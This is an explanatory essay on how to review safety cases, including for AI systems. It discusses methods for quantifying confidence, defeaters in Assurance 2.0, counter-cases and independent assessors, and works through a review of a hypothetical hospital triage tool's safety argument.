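NASA has funded research on whether writing safety cases makes systems safer. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In a second report in 2017, the team surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed about a dozen practitioners, and set out the evidence for and against seven benefits that supporters claim. Habli and colleagues cite the second report for the critics' point that robust evidence of effectiveness is lacking. They acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because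 the method seems sensible, although no one has shown conclusively that it works.

Better evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare, most safety cases are confidential, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes many other things at the same time. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins add that the same question could be asked of every other safety activity, which is fair but is not a reason to trust safety cases more.

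### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to make review more objective by calculating how confident a reader should be in the top claim. An analyst scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested twelve of these methods for NASA. They reproduced each method's published example where they could, then changed it to see whether the answer still made sense.

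They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test. The first two rows below come from one method and the last from another.

| Change to the example | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence about one of 21 hazards turns out to be very bad | 80% | 77% |
| The analyst then counts 19 of the other hazards as one | 77% | 8% |
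| Trust in the completeness of the hazard list falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90% | 86% |

In the first row, good evidence about 20 hazards hides bad evidence about the other one, although a single uncontrolled hazard can kill people. In the second row, the analyst has divided up the hazards differently, but the system and the evidence are the same. In the last row, someone who almost completely distrusts the hazard list is still supposed to be 86% confident that the system is safe.

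The inventors of these methods had little evidence that the methods worked. For one method they had run an experiment with 31 students, and for another they had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway's examples show that a bad safety case can get a high score, though not how often the methods go wrong in practice. A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of doubts behind a confidence figure before giving the figure any weight.

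### Looking for defeaters

A more promising remedy is to make safety case writers search for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a claim. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) sets the demanding standard that an argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers have considered the hazards and doubts so thoroughly that no new information would change the conclusion.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield have developed this idea into a method called Assurance 2.0. The people writing a safety case explain why each step in the argument follows, and they write down and investigate the reasons it might not, which are called defeaters. They can then refute a defeater, change the system or the claim, or accept the remaining doubt and explain why it is small. They record all this so that later reviewers can see which objections the writers considered. One defeater for the Nimrod would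 have been "perhaps this compartment has no fire suppression system", and an engineer could have checked it by looking inside an aircraft.

The method also asks whether evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A simple measure is a ratio:

*strength of evidence* = chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if the claim is false

Suppose a hospital thinks a scan-reading program has a 50% chance of being safe. On an easy test, a safe program would pass 99% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 1.1, so a pass raises the hospital's confidence only from 50% to 52%. On a harder test, a safe program would pass 95% of the time and an unsafe one 19%. The ratio is 5, so a pass raises confidence to 83%. A safety case author with confirmation bias may prefer the easy test because the program is more likely to pass it.

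These chances are often guesses, so the ratio is more useful for choosing between tests than for scoring a whole safety case. Assurance 2.0 also calls for a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which developers of neural networks do not have. An honest assessment of an AI system will often end with a long list of remaining doubts and a narrower claim.

### Independent assessors, counter-cases and publication

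People who write a safety case may not search very hard for reasons to reject it, so someone else should search too. Having an independent adviser did not help in the Nimrod case, so readers of an externally reviewed safety case should ask what the reviewers read, whether they could run their own tests, who paid them, and whether they could have stopped the release. Readers should also ask whether the reviewers examined the argument itself or only the process behind it, which is what TÜV SÜD examined in its audit of Waymo's safety case programme.

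Assessors can avoid adopting the company's way of thinking by listing the hazards they expect before they open the safety case. If their list includes a child alone in a robotaxi and the company's does not, they have found a gap they might have missed if they had read the company's list first.

A stronger version is a counter-case, in which a separate team gets the same data and argues that the system is unsafe. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested this for the most capable AI models and called it a "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a good objection to the name, but Haddon-Cave's risk case was a reformed safety case, not an opposing argument, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether a counter-case would work.

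A determined team writing a counter-case can always raise another doubt, so someone who understands both arguments has to judge which doubts matter. This adds to the expense of the method, which is probably worthwhile only for systems that could kill people or cause very large losses.

When a safety case is published, people other than its appointed reviewers can criticise it. The team that introduced Paige in English hospitals published its hazard ratings, so anyone could later compare them with the false alarms in real use. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting patients' data or not helping attackers, but they can usually remove the sensitive details and still publish the claims, the assumptions and the list of unresolved doubts.

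### Reviewing an argument for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool in its emergency department. Arriving patients answer questions on a tablet, and the tool sorts them into those who need urgent care and those who can wait. The supplier's argument below is a made-up example. It is in italics, with a reviewer's comments after each line.

*The tool is safe for use in the emergency department.*

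The claim is too vague to test. A better version would be that the tool misses no more than 1 in 100 urgent adult patients, and no more than the nurses miss now.

*In a test on 4,000 past patients, it was right 98% of the time.*

Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for the triage tool, which made 80 mistakes in 4,000 patients and so was right 98% of the time. If 200 of the patients were urgent, a tool that told everybody to wait would have been right 95% of the time. If 40 of the triage tool's mistakes were urgent patients told to wait, it missed a fifth of the urgent patients. The reviewer needs to know how many urgent patients the tool missed.

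*The test patients were adults who answered in English.*

The test data are unrepresentative because the department also treats children and people who need an interpreter. Suppose the tool misses 2% of urgent patients in the groups tested but 20% in the groups left out, and that the groups left out make up 15% of urgent patients. It would then miss 4.7% of all urgent patients, more than twice the rate in the test. The hospital could test the tool on the missing groups or exclude them from the claim.

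*Version 3 passed the test, and the hospital will receive version 4, which is more advanced.*

The safety case for version 4 relies on test results from version 3. The supplier should run version 4 on the same patients and report which ones each version missed, not just how many, because version 4 could catch ten patients that version 3 missed and miss ten others that version 3 caught. The supplier should also test version 4 on new patients, in case its developers used the original ones to improve the tool.

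*Patients with a heart attack will report chest pain.*

The assumption that a heart attack causes chest pain is untested, and it is false for some patients. Older people and people with diabetes, for example, can have a heart attack without chest pain. The supplier can test the assumption by checking records to see what patients with confirmed heart attacks reported when they arrived.

*A nurse sees every patient and will correct any mistake.*

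The supplier assumes that a clinician will catch the tool's errors but has not measured whether one does. If the tool misses 20 urgent patients in 1,000, nurses who catch 90% of them would leave 2 undetected, while busy nurses who catch only 30% would leave 14. More seriously, the tool decides who can wait, so a nurse may not see a wrongly sorted patient for two hours. The hospital should measure how long nurses take to reach these patients, and use actors or simulated records to test whether nurses notice the mistake.

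*Another hospital has used the tool for six months without a reported incident.*

The supplier is treating a lack of reports as proof that nothing went wrong. If the tool sent a patient to wait and the patient went home and died, the other hospital might never have connected the two events. Following up 500 urgent patients and finding no harmful mistakes would be real evidence. By the rule of three, it would put the rate of such mistakes among urgent patients below 0.6%, with about 95% confidence.

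*All identified hazards have been reduced to an acceptable level, as the hazard log shows.*

The reviewer should check the log and count the hazards that are still open, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod. A claim about "identified" hazards also excludes any that the supplier did not consider, which may include a patient getting worse after the tool has sorted them, or a network failure that leaves the tablets showing old results.

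These faults mean that the supplier hasn't established that the tool is safe, though they don't prove that it is dangerous. The reviewer should therefore refuse the claim as written. The hospital could still collect most of the missing evidence by running version 4 as a silent trial.

### Who can review AI safety cases

That review took some knowledge of statistics, emergency medicine and how AI suppliers update their products, a combination few people have. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, drawing on the York researcher Tim Kelly, says that organisations often overlook the skills needed to criticise a safety case, though they recognise those needed to write one. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) notes that people review these arguments by hand and that the expertise is expensive.

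A regulator could put together a panel with a clinician or driver trainer, a machine-learning engineer and a safety engineer. Reviewers in the airspace study found dozens of faults without being specialists in the field, which suggests that outsiders can help too. But those reviewers could judge only the reasoning. A reader with no access to a Nimrod, whether a person or a computer program, would have found nothing illogical in the claim that a fire suppression system reduced the danger of fire.

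Reviewers also have limited time. Graydon and Holloway note that a safety argument may contain thousands of steps and references to evidence. Checking 2,000 references at an hour each would take one person more than a year. Reviewers should therefore check everything that supports the most serious claims and a random sample of the rest. If 5% of the references do not support the claims they are cited for, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

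Even a skilled reviewer may not be allowed to see the evidence. A reviewer who has only the written argument can judge whether the test results would support the claim if they were accurate. One who has the full reports can check whether the company left out bad results, and one who has access to the system can run new tests, including ones the developers did not prepare for. A regulator should insist on access to the system when a failure could kill someone, and should have the power to refuse approval without it.

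A hospital or bank that buys a product usually has less power, and may have to test the supplier's claims itself. An assessor who has seen confidential evidence can help buyers by publishing what the supplier disclosed, what it withheld, which faults the assessor found and which remain.

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of safety cases. This is a particular problem for AI, because companies compete with regulators for the same specialists and usually pay more. Regulators could share reviewers across sectors, since a person who can spot an unrepresentative test set in a hospital's safety case can also spot one in a bank's or a carmaker's. They could also charge applicants for the review, as many device and aviation authorities do, as long as the regulator chooses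 the reviewers and the fee does not depend on the result.
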